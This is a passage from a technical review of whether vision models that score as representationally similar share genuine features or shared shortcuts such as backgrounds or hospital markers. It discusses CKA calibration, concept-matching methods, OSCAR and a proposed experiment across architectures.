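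Huh and colleagues accept part of this. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less but reflect them more accurately, and they note that shortcuts may be efficient for single-purpose systems. Their argument about multiple tasks is the best reason to expect genuine features, since a network can't identify a bird's species or posture from the background. But a network that encodes the bird for those tasks can still use the background to separate waterbirds from landbirds.

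### How much convergence remains after calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the reported convergence came from model size. Wider layers raise CKA when there are too few comparison images. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so the best match among them tends to be higher by chance.

To correct for this, they shuffle the order of one model's inputs many times and recompute the score after each shuffle. They then find a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the original score $s$:

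$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. If a study reports the best match among many layers, the method repeats that search after every shuffle.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability:

| Metric | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
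|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how the items are arranged overall. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) is more sceptical, finding that vision and language models share only coarse meanings, and that the link between a language model's strength and its similarity to vision models is weaker for recent models.

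Calibration does not remove similarity that comes from a shortcut, because shuffling breaks every correspondence between two representations, whatever caused it. The object-only and cue-only networks from the toy model score 0.81 on images where bird and background match 95% of the time. With 1,000 images the threshold would be about 0.004, so the calibrated score would still be 0.81.

### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

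In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) develop the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two networks that solve the same hard task should be alike. They mainly want to explain why networks resemble brains. Across several domains, networks that perform better at their tasks tend to predict neural activity better.

Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a shift turns one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their neurons match one to one, apart from scaling. A neuron counts as "used" if its nonlinearity affects the next layer on the task's inputs. With ReLU, for example, the neuron's input must be negative for some images and positive for others, and its output must have a nonzero weight in the next layer.

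The difficulty of a task at a given layer is $m$, the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that design can reach a chosen level of performance. Suppose that two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and that one of them reaches this level with $d$ neurons in the earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi prove, under some further conditions on the used neurons, that

$$\text{share of neurons that match} \geq \frac{m}{d}.$$

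If the layer has 100 neurons and the task requires at least 80, at least 80% of the layer's neurons match. Another set of theorems shows that weak alignment at the last layer implies alignment at all earlier layers, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable, and that the choice of metric matters little when tasks are hard.

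The theorems apply most directly to networks with few or no spare neurons, and many image classifiers are probably far from minimal. Approximate versions cover networks that are only roughly aligned. A more basic problem is that both difficulty and alignment depend on the set of inputs that defines the task. If bird and background match in every image of that set, the object-only and cue-only networks have identical activations and are perfectly aligned, even in the strong sense. They would disagree about a waterbird on land, but the set contains no such image.

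A reliable shortcut can also make a task easier in this theory's sense. If the position of a white square reveals the class, a network may need very few neurons, and the smallest networks that solve the task may all use the square. A hard task favours genuine features only if it includes inputs where the shortcut fails.

### Shared sparse features

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of what models share. They suppose that each input has a few attributes from a long list, and that a model represents it by adding up one direction for each attribute:

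$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X) \odot M(X)) + \eta.$$

Here $Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input has, and is the same for every model. The directions $A$, the strengths $M$ and the noise $\eta$ differ between models. (The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries.)

The researchers looked for such attributes with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In one analysis of 30 models, the autoencoders had a dictionary of 16,384 items and used 128 of them for each input. The sparse features often aligned better between vision and language models than the original activations did, which supports the idea that shared attributes cause much of the similarity.

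Alignment between language models and text-embedding models was also higher for common words. This pattern is consistent with noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. The theory also helps explain the results after calibration. If noise and differences between models are small, inputs that share many attributes are neighbours in every model, even when the distances between them differ from model to model.

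But "on water" is as much an attribute of a duck photograph as "has webbed feet". Two models could share both, and the theory doesn't predict which one a classifier's readout uses. If the result for common words extends to images, common backgrounds would be among the features on which models align best.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether models use the same features. For each word, it finds the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These directions largely match between language and vision models after a rotation. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to part of an image's representation made a vision-language model name a different object there. This suggests that representations affect outputs in partly similar ways across the models. The result doesn't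 show which visual cues lead a model to answer "duck", and water could be one of them.

### The case that shared data cause agreement

Models may instead agree because they learn from the same or overlapping data and the same cues are easy for them to learn. Huh and colleagues expect a bias towards simple solutions to produce convergence, but that bias could equally favour a background over a bird, as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments on availability.

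*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to one another than trained ones were. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. Similarity was also strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, so high similarity did not show that they had found the right solution.

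*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an internal state responds to both ducks and ponds, does it represent ducks, ponds, or "duck or pond"? The paper argues that metrics based on how representations vary together cannot distinguish these possibilities, so convergence between models may reflect spurious correlations.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known evidence that models share cues which people would not accept as genuine. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. The same alteration often fools other networks, even ones with different architectures. The paper attributes this to "non-robust features", which predict the label in ordinary images but stop doing so,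 or point to the wrong label, after a tiny deliberate change.

To test whether these features are useful on their own, they altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different, chosen class. They then gave the image that class as its new label. To a person, a picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" and look simply mislabelled. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones:

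| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the labels consistently contradict what the images visibly show. Every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still far above the 10% expected by chance, so the networks must have learned much of what they knew from changes that people cannot see.

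Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were more easily fooled by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. This suggests that networks with different designs learn the same invisible cues. The researchers expect this to happen even if the networks train on separate samples from the same source.

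The paper acknowledges early objections. Goh found that a small part of the accuracy with randomly chosen classes could come from visible features that leaked into the new labels. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no non-robust features, so these features do not explain every adversarial example.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how widely useful the features are, testing them with supervised training and three self-supervised methods. They made one set of images that kept only the features used by an ordinary classifier (non-robust features), and another that kept only those used by a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes (robust features). For each set, they divided each method's accuracy with those images by its accuracy with natural ones, and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, this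 was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. In the original supervised results, the two had looked almost equally useful (0.823 and 0.854).

Adversarial examples showed the same pattern, transferring well between three supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts". They also found that training on the supposedly robust images gave little protection against a stronger attack. The original finding that supervised networks share invisible cues has held up better than the claim that these cues are useful in general.

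### Experiments that vary the data or the architecture

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture fixed and varied what pairs of networks had in common. In one experiment, they trained pairs of ResNet-18s on two sets of images with the same classes and controlled the share of images that appeared in both. They trained ten pairs for each condition, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Similarity generally rose with the overlap.

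They also kept the images the same and varied the task. Each image had a shape, a digit and a colour. At the lowest task overlap, one network was trained to classify the shape and the other the digit. At the highest, both were trained to classify all three properties, which made 800 classes. Similarity generally rose with task overlap too, and across the experiments it was highest when both the data and the task overlapped more.

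These results support both sides, since shared tasks are part of the argument for convergence and shared data are part of the argument against it. However, two subsets of CIFAR-10 are not independent, even if they share no images, because the same people collected the images in the same way and both subsets have the same accidental correlations. Li, Vu and colleagues also measured similarity rather than reliance on particular cues, so their results don't show whether the networks shared shortcuts.

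Matching performance does not guarantee matching representations either. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) took networks with the same design but different training histories and trained them on the same handwritten digits. They reached similar accuracy, but their representations still differed after 50,000 further updates. The experiment used only a small convolutional network, and longer training might have closed the gap.

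*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) instead kept the objective fixed and varied the vision model. The networks learned to predict how a scene would change, starting from different pretrained vision models. Those that started from transformers became more alike during training, while the one that started from a ResNet remained different. Some agreement therefore depends on having similar architectures, even when the task is the same.

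### How much should agreement change one's mind?

Suppose that a researcher finds a feature on which one model relies, and then checks whether a second model relies on it too. Bayes' rule gives the effect of agreement on the odds that the feature is genuine:

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{shortcut})}.$$

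The last fraction determines how much the researcher learns. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that genuine features and shortcuts were equally likely at the start:

| Second model's training data | Agree if genuine | Agree if shortcut | Factor | Probability that the feature is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first model's | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% |
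| Collected independently, but with much the same correlation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Collected independently, mostly without the correlation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |

Agreement between models trained on the same data barely changes the odds that a feature is genuine, because the models agree on 80% of shortcuts as well as 90% of genuine features.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In the extreme case where the training data alone determine whether models adopt a feature, 100 models trained on the same data either all adopt it or none do. Their agreement still changes the odds that the feature is genuine by a factor of only 1.1. If models trained on two more independent datasets also adopted the feature, each dataset would multiply the odds by 4.5, for a combined factor of about 20, and the probability would rise to 95%. This assumes the datasets don't share accidental correlations.

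With these figures, disagreement is more informative than agreement when the data are shared. If the second model does not rely on the feature, the factor is 0.1/0.2, which halves the odds and lowers the probability to 33%.

### Which kinds of agreement carry information?

Agreement between models trained on independently collected datasets is evidence that they don't rely on cues that come from how the data were collected, because a watermark from one photo agency or a metal token from one hospital is unlikely to predict the same label elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against reliance on correlations that exist in the world, because any large collection of duck photographs will probably contain a lot of water. Two classifiers fine-tuned on separate datasets could also have inherited the same shortcut from ImageNet if both started from ImageNet weights.

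Agreement between models trained with different objectives helps rule out cues that only one kind of training favours, such as the non-robust features of supervised networks. It is weaker evidence against spurious cues that are plainly visible in the shared images. Kang and colleagues' three transformers, for example, were trained differently but relied most on an object's surroundings for the same three classes. Agreement between different architectures trained on the same data with the same objective is weaker evidence still, since supervised networks of different designs share even cues that people cannot see.

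Agreement under changed conditions can be much stronger evidence, as long as the models agree on the correct label. Two networks that rely on the background also agree about a waterbird on land, because both label it a landbird. Suppose that both label such images correctly, and that the probability of this is 0.9 if they rely on the bird and 0.05 if they rely on the background. The odds that they rely on the bird then rise by a factor of 18, even if both learned from the same photographs.

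## How can a shared shortcut be told from a shared genuine feature?

A similarity score alone can't show whether two models share a shortcut or a genuine feature. Researchers also need evidence from experiments that change the suspected cue, models trained without it, and data in which it no longer predicts the label, and they have to decide what the label means.

### The symmetry problem

A similarity metric takes two matrices of numbers, and nothing in them identifies one column as the bird and another as the background. Suppose a researcher compares two toy networks, $(a \cdot o,\ b \cdot c)$ and $(a' \cdot o,\ b' \cdot c)$, but swaps the labels on the bird and background values. In the CKA formula, this exchanges $a$ with $b$ and $a'$ with $b'$, and the result is the same whether or not the images are balanced. Every other metric also gives the same result as before, because the activations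 haven't changed.

Two cue-only networks therefore have a CKA of 1, and so do two object-only networks. Yet the cue-only networks would mislabel every landbird on water, while the object-only networks would label them all correctly.

Labels help distinguish a shared shortcut from a shared genuine feature. In a cue-balanced set, bird type matches the label in every image but the background matches it in only half, so a researcher can check which of the two a shared direction follows. This check fails when bird type and background always match. It also depends on a person's choice of what to label, since relabelling the same images "water" and "land" would make the background the genuine feature without changing the activations.

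### Evidence from outside the score

The most direct evidence comes from changing the cue and recording what happens to the prediction. Counting how often the label flips can miss some of a network's reliance. If a toy network's output is $z = 3o + 2c$, moving a waterbird from water to land lowers $z$ from 5 to 1. The label stays the same, but the network is now much closer to changing its answer. Wang and Lu therefore measure the change in the output score for the class that the network originally predicted:

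$$\Delta_q(x) = z_k(x) - z_k(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where $x$ is the image, $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same image without the cue $q$, and $z_k$ is the score for the predicted class $k$.

This measure assumes that the edit changes only the cue. Wang and Lu discard an edited image if the cue is still there, if other content has changed noticeably, or if the editing has left obvious traces. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, they can rebuild each image from its parts. Ordinary photographs can't be rebuilt this way, and covering a cue with a grey patch can change the prediction just because the patch is unfamiliar. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* avoids patches by deleting tokens from the input, but convolutional networks have no tokens, so comparing them with transformers requires editing the pixels.

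*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) suggests that training methods reduce reliance on a shortcut most easily when it can be isolated from the object. Edits have a similar limit, since the lake behind a duck can be replaced without changing the duck, but the texture of its feathers can't. Reliance on a cue also doesn't prove that the cue is a shortcut, because removing the duck's bill, a genuine feature, would probably lower the score for "waterbird" too.

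A different kind of evidence comes from a reference model, which researchers train on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. It shows how a network behaves when the cue is of little use in training. Comparing it with another model assumes that the two were otherwise trained the same way, which is hard to arrange with real data. Achara and colleagues used 2,500 photographs in each of three groups to train one reference model, but could find only 1,374 for the fourth group, blond men. A reference model can also learn the cue from other data. Theirs started from ImageNet weights, and they don't assume it is free of shortcuts.

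Testing on data where the correlation fails requires no edited images or second model. But new data usually differ in several ways at once. X-rays from a new hospital lack the first hospital's metal token and also come from different scanners and patients, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it. Good accuracy rules out only shortcuts that would have failed on the new images.

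All these tests check whether a model relies on a cue, but people still have to decide whether the cue is a genuine feature of the class. The human-drawn boxes in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* make it easy to apply that decision to thousands of images, but a watermark printed across a duck would fall inside the box and be treated as part of the duck.

### Matching concepts across models

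A single score also doesn't show which features two models share. Concept-matching methods break one model's representation into recurring visual patterns, called concepts, and search for each one in the other model. Researchers can then look at example images and judge what the models have in common.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, introduce a method called RSVC, which can compare a convolutional network with a transformer:

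1. For one class, collect the images that each model assigns to it, and cut them into patches.
2. Run the patches through the first model and approximate its activations as a product, $A_1 \approx U_1 W_1$. Each row of $W_1$ is a concept, and the matching column of $U_1$ records how strongly each patch shows it.
3. Use linear regression to predict each column of $U_1$ from the second model's activations, with a penalty that favours using few neurons.
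4. Correlate the predicted values with the real ones. A high correlation means that the second model also encodes the concept.

One test of RSVC used a planted cue. Two ResNet-18s learned to identify bird species from photographs. For the first network, a pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. For the second, the square appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it gave no information about the species. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. One of the first network's concepts responded mainly to the pink square. The second network's similarity to that concept was close to 0, but its similarity to two other concepts was high. Unlike a low CKA score, this result identifies what differs between the networks.

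The test was an easy one, however, because the second network had apparently learned not to encode the square, or at least not in a form that regression could recover. If both networks had encoded it, regression would have found a match even if only one relied on it.

RSVC also estimates how much each concept contributes to the predictions of the model it came from. In a replacement test, the researchers replaced a concept's values in that model with values predicted from the other model, then passed the result to the classifier. Replacing an important concept changed the output more when the other model predicted it poorly, but unimportant concepts showed no such pattern. The test links a mismatch to one model's behaviour but doesn't show whether the other model uses the concept. To establish shared reliance, a researcher would need to extract concepts from both models and check that the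 matched ones matter to the predictions of each.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, learn a single dictionary of 6,144 concepts for DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels. At each training step, their autoencoder represents the activations of one model, chosen at random, using a few of these concepts. It is trained to reconstruct the activations of all three models from those few.

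More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three models. The shared concepts that the researchers illustrate include dogs' faces and animals' open jaws, but also plain colours and the contrast between a bird and the sky. A shared dictionary can therefore contain both potential shortcuts and potential genuine features. The names people give concepts may also be too narrow. One concept responded to brown grass, but when the researchers generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, the images for some models also contained birds.

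Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most widely shared. A concept's importance correlated with how often it was active in all three models at once, at 0.63 across all concepts and 0.89 among those that were often active in all three. But "importance" here means how much a concept contributes to reconstructing the models' activations, not to their predictions. It also depends on the concept's average activation, which tends to be higher for concepts that are active more often, so part of the correlation may come from how the two measures are defined.

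Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.01). They compared 162 models on 22,248 pictures of objects, reduced each model's pattern of similarities between images to 50 dimensions, and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Human raters looked at the images with the highest values on 1,059 representative dimensions. The raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions grouped images by object or concept, sometimes along with appearance.

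Raters can't tell whether a dimension that groups pictures of ducks responds to the ducks or to the water around them, so their judgments don't show that shared features are mostly genuine. Only editing the pictures to separate the ducks from the water would settle this. The raters also often disagreed, with the typical rater giving the majority's answer 67% of the time.

Matching concepts can also hide differences. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares a small digit classifier early in training, at 94% accuracy, with the same classifier at the end, at 98%. A standard concept method produced nearly the same example images for both. The paper's alternative, RDX, searches for groups of images that one model places close together and the other places far apart. It ranks each image's neighbours by distance and gives most weight to the closest,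 so a change from 1st to 101st neighbour between models counts for much more than a change from 500th to 600th.

RDX is designed to find differences, but it could help find shared shortcuts if researchers used it to compare each suspect model with a reference model of the same architecture. If the same groups of images set both suspects apart from their references, a person could examine those images for a common cue, even one nobody had thought to test.

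Researchers who already have a list of possible cues can check how complete it is. *ICON decomposition* (2026) divides the variance of a layer's activations into shares explained by each named concept, a share explained by the outcome, and an unexplained share. If the unexplained share is large, the list may be missing something. The list can also be incomplete when that share is small, because a low-variance cue such as a rare watermark can still affect predictions.

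*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a way to test whether two networks compute their answers in the same way, without identifying the features they use. The method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on a task, then checks whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If not, the two networks count as using the same algorithm. On a task in which language models had to complete a sentence with the right name, the score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of models but only 0.13 between them, where 1 means that the networks are indistinguishable. This agreed with earlier studies of how these models do the task. The method might help to remove irrelevant differences between image classifiers, but it wouldn't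 solve the symmetry problem, since two classifiers that used only the background would count as using the same algorithm.

### Comparing image regions with OSCAR

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues introduced in December 2025, compares models by the parts of an image that they use. It takes a classifier under test and compares it with a second classifier trained to recognise a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex, that could be serving as a shortcut. The method works as follows:

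1. Train the attribute classifier, along with a balanced baseline. The baseline learns the same task as the test model, but from data in which the attribute barely predicts the label.
2. For each model and each test image, make an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the output.
3. Divide the image into regions, average the map within each region, and rank the regions by importance.
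4. Take each region's median rank across all the test images, which gives one overall ranking for each model.
5. Calculate the correlation between the rankings of the test model and the attribute classifier, after removing whatever the baseline's ranking explains in either.

The last step gives a partial correlation. If $\rho_{TA}$ is the ordinary correlation between the test model's ranking and the attribute classifier's, and $\rho_{TB}$ and $\rho_{AB}$ are their correlations with the baseline's, then

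$$\rho_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{1 - \rho_{TB}^2}\ \sqrt{1 - \rho_{AB}^2}}.$$

Suppose both correlations with the baseline are 0.5. If $\rho_{TA}$ is 0.25, the baseline fully explains it and the partial correlation is 0. If $\rho_{TA}$ is 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.6, so the test model and the attribute classifier favour some of the same regions to a degree that the task alone doesn't explain.

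Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on three datasets. For the faces and X-rays, they trained the test models on 10,000 images, of which all but 50 followed the association between attribute and label. The ranges below cover different ways of dividing the images into regions:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Partial correlation, ResNet-50 | Partial correlation, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
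| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI (brain scans) | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

The researchers then raised the share of exceptions in the face and X-ray training data in stages, from 0.5% to 40%. Accuracy on the worst group improved and the partial correlations fell, to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. On the X-rays, the ordinary correlation between the test model and the attribute classifier hardly changed, so detecting the effect required the baseline.

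Testing whether the models encode gender would have missed most of the difference between them. Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the last hidden layer of the ResNet-50s trained on faces. It did almost equally well with the test model (an AUC of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and the balanced baseline (0.972), even though the baseline was far more accurate on its worst group.

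This result supports their case against looking for shortcuts in latent space, the space of a network's internal activations. They argue that metrics such as CKA can show where and how two networks are similar, but don't connect the similarity to anything visible in the image. OSCAR produces a map of the regions responsible, which a radiologist could examine. Image regions also mean the same thing for every architecture, unlike neurons and layers. The method gave similar results for a vision transformer, using a different kind of attribution map.

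The researchers also tested the regions by reducing the weight of those linked to gender and increasing the weight of those linked to the task, just before the final layer. On faces, this raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, whereas randomly rearranged maps left it at 21.1% on average. The InceptionV3's rose from 17.2% to 38.0%. On X-rays, the same technique made little difference: one model improved from 25.9% to 30.3% and the other fell from 34.6% to 33.4%.

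But location doesn't always show which cue a model uses. A bird's colour and its outline occupy the same pixels, so a region's rank can't show which of them matters. The images also have to line up, as faces and X-rays roughly do, so OSCAR would be unsuitable for images of randomly placed dots. OSCAR also depends on accurate attribution maps, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* cites evidence that some attribution methods produce plausible maps even for untrained networks.

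Researchers could look for a shared shortcut by applying OSCAR to two models, using the same attribute classifier for both and a suitable baseline for each. A high partial correlation for each model would suggest that both use regions that reveal the attribute, although they might use different details within those regions.

### When people disagree about the cue

Habitat is real evidence about a bird's species. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and a blurred image shows a bird on water that, judged by shape alone, is four times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird. If 95% of birds appear on the matching background, a waterbird is 19 times as likely as a landbird to be on water. Assuming the blur is unrelated to the background, the combined odds are 19 to 4 that the bird is a waterbird, a probability of 83%. If backgrounds match only half the time, the water adds no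 information, and the probability that the bird is a landbird is 80%.

A model that has learned the first rule therefore makes the best available guess in one setting but a poor one in the other. An app that identifies birds for walkers near where its training photographs were taken could reasonably use habitat. Habitat would be a poor guide in a survey of species moving into new habitats, where the most important birds to identify are those in unusual places.

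Chest drains raise a similar question. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to remove air or fluid from around a lung, and Achara and colleagues list it among the known shortcuts in X-rays. In a hospital's archive, a drain can be a strong sign of a collapsed lung, because doctors had already found and treated the condition when they took the image. Whether a model should use the drain depends on what the hospital wants to know:

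| Intended use | Does the drain help? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Counting past cases in an archive | Yes, if the hospital treated patients in much the same way throughout | Legitimate evidence |
| Finding patients whom nobody has diagnosed yet | No, because they have no drain | Shortcut |
| Checking whether a treated lung has expanded again | No, because the drain can be there before and after recovery | Shortcut |

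If 70% of the collapsed lungs in the archive have drains, a model that looks only for drains will find 70% of those cases and none of the undiagnosed ones. The similarity score between two such models on a given set of X-rays would be the same in all three uses.

Researchers can handle these disputes by writing down, before testing, which changes to an image should leave the model's answer the same. Adding or removing a drain should make no difference to a model used to find undiagnosed patients, but it may to one used to count past cases. People can then agree on how the models behave even if they disagree about what belongs on the list.

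### A procedure for two models

Suppose a researcher has decided that the background should not affect bird classification, and wants to know whether a convolutional network, A, and a transformer, B, both use it as a shortcut.

The first task is to measure each model's reliance by putting the same birds on both backgrounds. Different architectures can produce output scores on different scales, so it helps to compare the effect of changing the background with the effect of changing the bird. Let $m$ be the score for "waterbird" minus the score for "landbird". Relative reliance is then

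$$R = \frac{\text{average } |\Delta m| \text{ when the background changes}}{\text{average } |\Delta m| \text{ when the background changes} + \text{average } |\Delta m| \text{ when the bird changes}}.$$

For a toy network with $m = 3o + 2c$, changing the background moves $m$ by 4 and changing the bird moves it by 6, so $R$ is 0.4. With $m = o + 2c$, $R$ is 0.67. In the toy model, the background decides the label of mismatched images whenever $R$ is above 0.5. The researcher should also record the direction of the change, in case the two models associate water with opposite labels. Replacing one lake with another provides an estimate of how much the pasting itself affects the scores.

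The next step is to calculate the similarity of A and B on two sets of images, one cue-balanced and one with the original correlation. If the score is much higher on the correlated images, as it was for the object-only and cue-only networks, at least part of that similarity may come from the choice of images.

Even the balanced score is hard to interpret without reference models. The researcher therefore trains several networks of each architecture on birds with random backgrounds, then compares the similarity between A and B with the similarity between A and the references of B's architecture, and between B and the references of A's architecture. In the earlier example with architectural patterns, sharing the shortcut raised the score only from 0 to 0.06, but that small difference is informative if it is consistent across many random starts. Two references of different architectures would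 also score 0.06, because both use the bird, so the researcher can attribute the similarity of A and B to the background only by knowing how they were trained and what they rely on.

Concept matching can then identify what A and B share. The researcher extracts concepts from both models, looks for a matched concept that responds to water or forest, and estimates its importance to each model's predictions. Next, the researcher weakens that concept in each model, as in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, and measures $R$ again, with an unrelated concept of similar size weakened separately for comparison. Wang and Lu's results suggest weakening concepts before the later layers, where changing the activations at a cue's original location often no longer removes its effect.

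The combined results can form several patterns:

| Effect of changing the background | Similarity and concepts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large in both models, same direction | Similarity above the reference comparisons, and weakening a matched background concept lowers $R$ in both | A shared shortcut that the models encode in a similar way |
| Large in both, same direction | Similarity no higher than the reference comparisons, and no matched concept | A shared shortcut that the models encode differently, or that the methods fail to detect |
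| Large in both, opposite directions | A matched background concept that affects both | Both rely on the background, but it leads them to different errors |
| Large in only one | A matched background concept, but weakening it affects only one model | Both encode the background and one relies on it |
| Small in both | High similarity on balanced images, with matched concepts that follow the bird | Probably a shared genuine feature, although another shortcut remains possible |
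| Small in both | High similarity only on correlated images | Similarity that comes largely from the choice of images |

The second and fourth rows show why researchers should change the cue first. If they relied on the similarity score, they would miss the shared shortcut in one case and could wrongly infer a shared shortcut in the other.

### An experiment across architectures

*ReSi* tested shortcut affinity only between networks of the same architecture and, for images, with only one type of planted cue. A test across architectures would need to vary the architecture and the strength of the cue independently, include a natural cue, and check how metrics score networks that share a genuine feature as easy to see as the cue.

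Each image could combine a bird, a water or land background, and a small mark in one of two colours. The same groups of networks would then be trained for four architectures, such as a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, a standard vision transformer and a Swin:

| Group | What defines the label | What else predicts it | Networks per architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Bird | Nothing | 5 |
| Background as shortcut | Bird | Background, in 75%, 90% or 98% of images | 15 |
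| Mark as shortcut | Bird | Mark, at the same three rates | 15 |
| Background as genuine feature | Background | Nothing | 5 |
| Mark as genuine feature | Mark | Nothing | 5 |

This makes 180 networks and 12,150 pairs in which the two architectures differ. The last two groups are the control. Their images contain the same scenery, so the background is exactly as visible when it defines the label as when it is a shortcut. All the networks should start from random weights so that they can't inherit shortcuts from ImageNet.

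The three rates are only a starting point. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found that a ResNet-18 used mainly the object when a background or colour shortcut correlated weakly with the label, and mainly the shortcut when the correlation was strong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%, to test whether an explanation method could track a classifier's growing reliance on it. The method's attributions to real concepts correlated with the resulting accuracy gap at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. A short trial with many rates would show where reliance changes most for each architecture.

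Architectures differ in how readily they learn a cue, so a cue's rate in training is a poor measure of what a network has learned. The experiment should instead measure each network's reliance, $R$, on the background and on the mark separately. Two networks share a cue if both rely on it strongly and in the same direction.

The comparison images should include all eight combinations of bird, background and mark equally often. Using 1,250 images of each would give 10,000 in total, the number at which linear CKA became stable on ImageNet. Researchers could then test whether a metric gives higher scores to pairs of networks that share a cue than to pairs that rely on different ones, first within each combination of architectures and then across all combinations. They should compare pairs with similar accuracy, and check whether accuracy alone or the overall size of the activations distinguishes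 these pairs as well as the metric does. To estimate uncertainty, they should resample whole networks, because each network appears in many pairs.

A metric might succeed within each combination of architectures but fail when all the model pairs are ranked together. It would then be useful only with reference models of the same two architectures as the pair being tested. If it succeeded with the mark but not with the background, tests with planted cues would poorly predict its performance on photographs.

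The control groups test the symmetry argument. Two networks that rely on the background should get about the same similarity score whether the background is a shortcut or defines the label, provided that they encode it equally strongly and have little else in common. If a metric consistently gave one kind of pair higher scores, researchers would need to look for another difference between the groups, such as how much the networks had also learned about birds.
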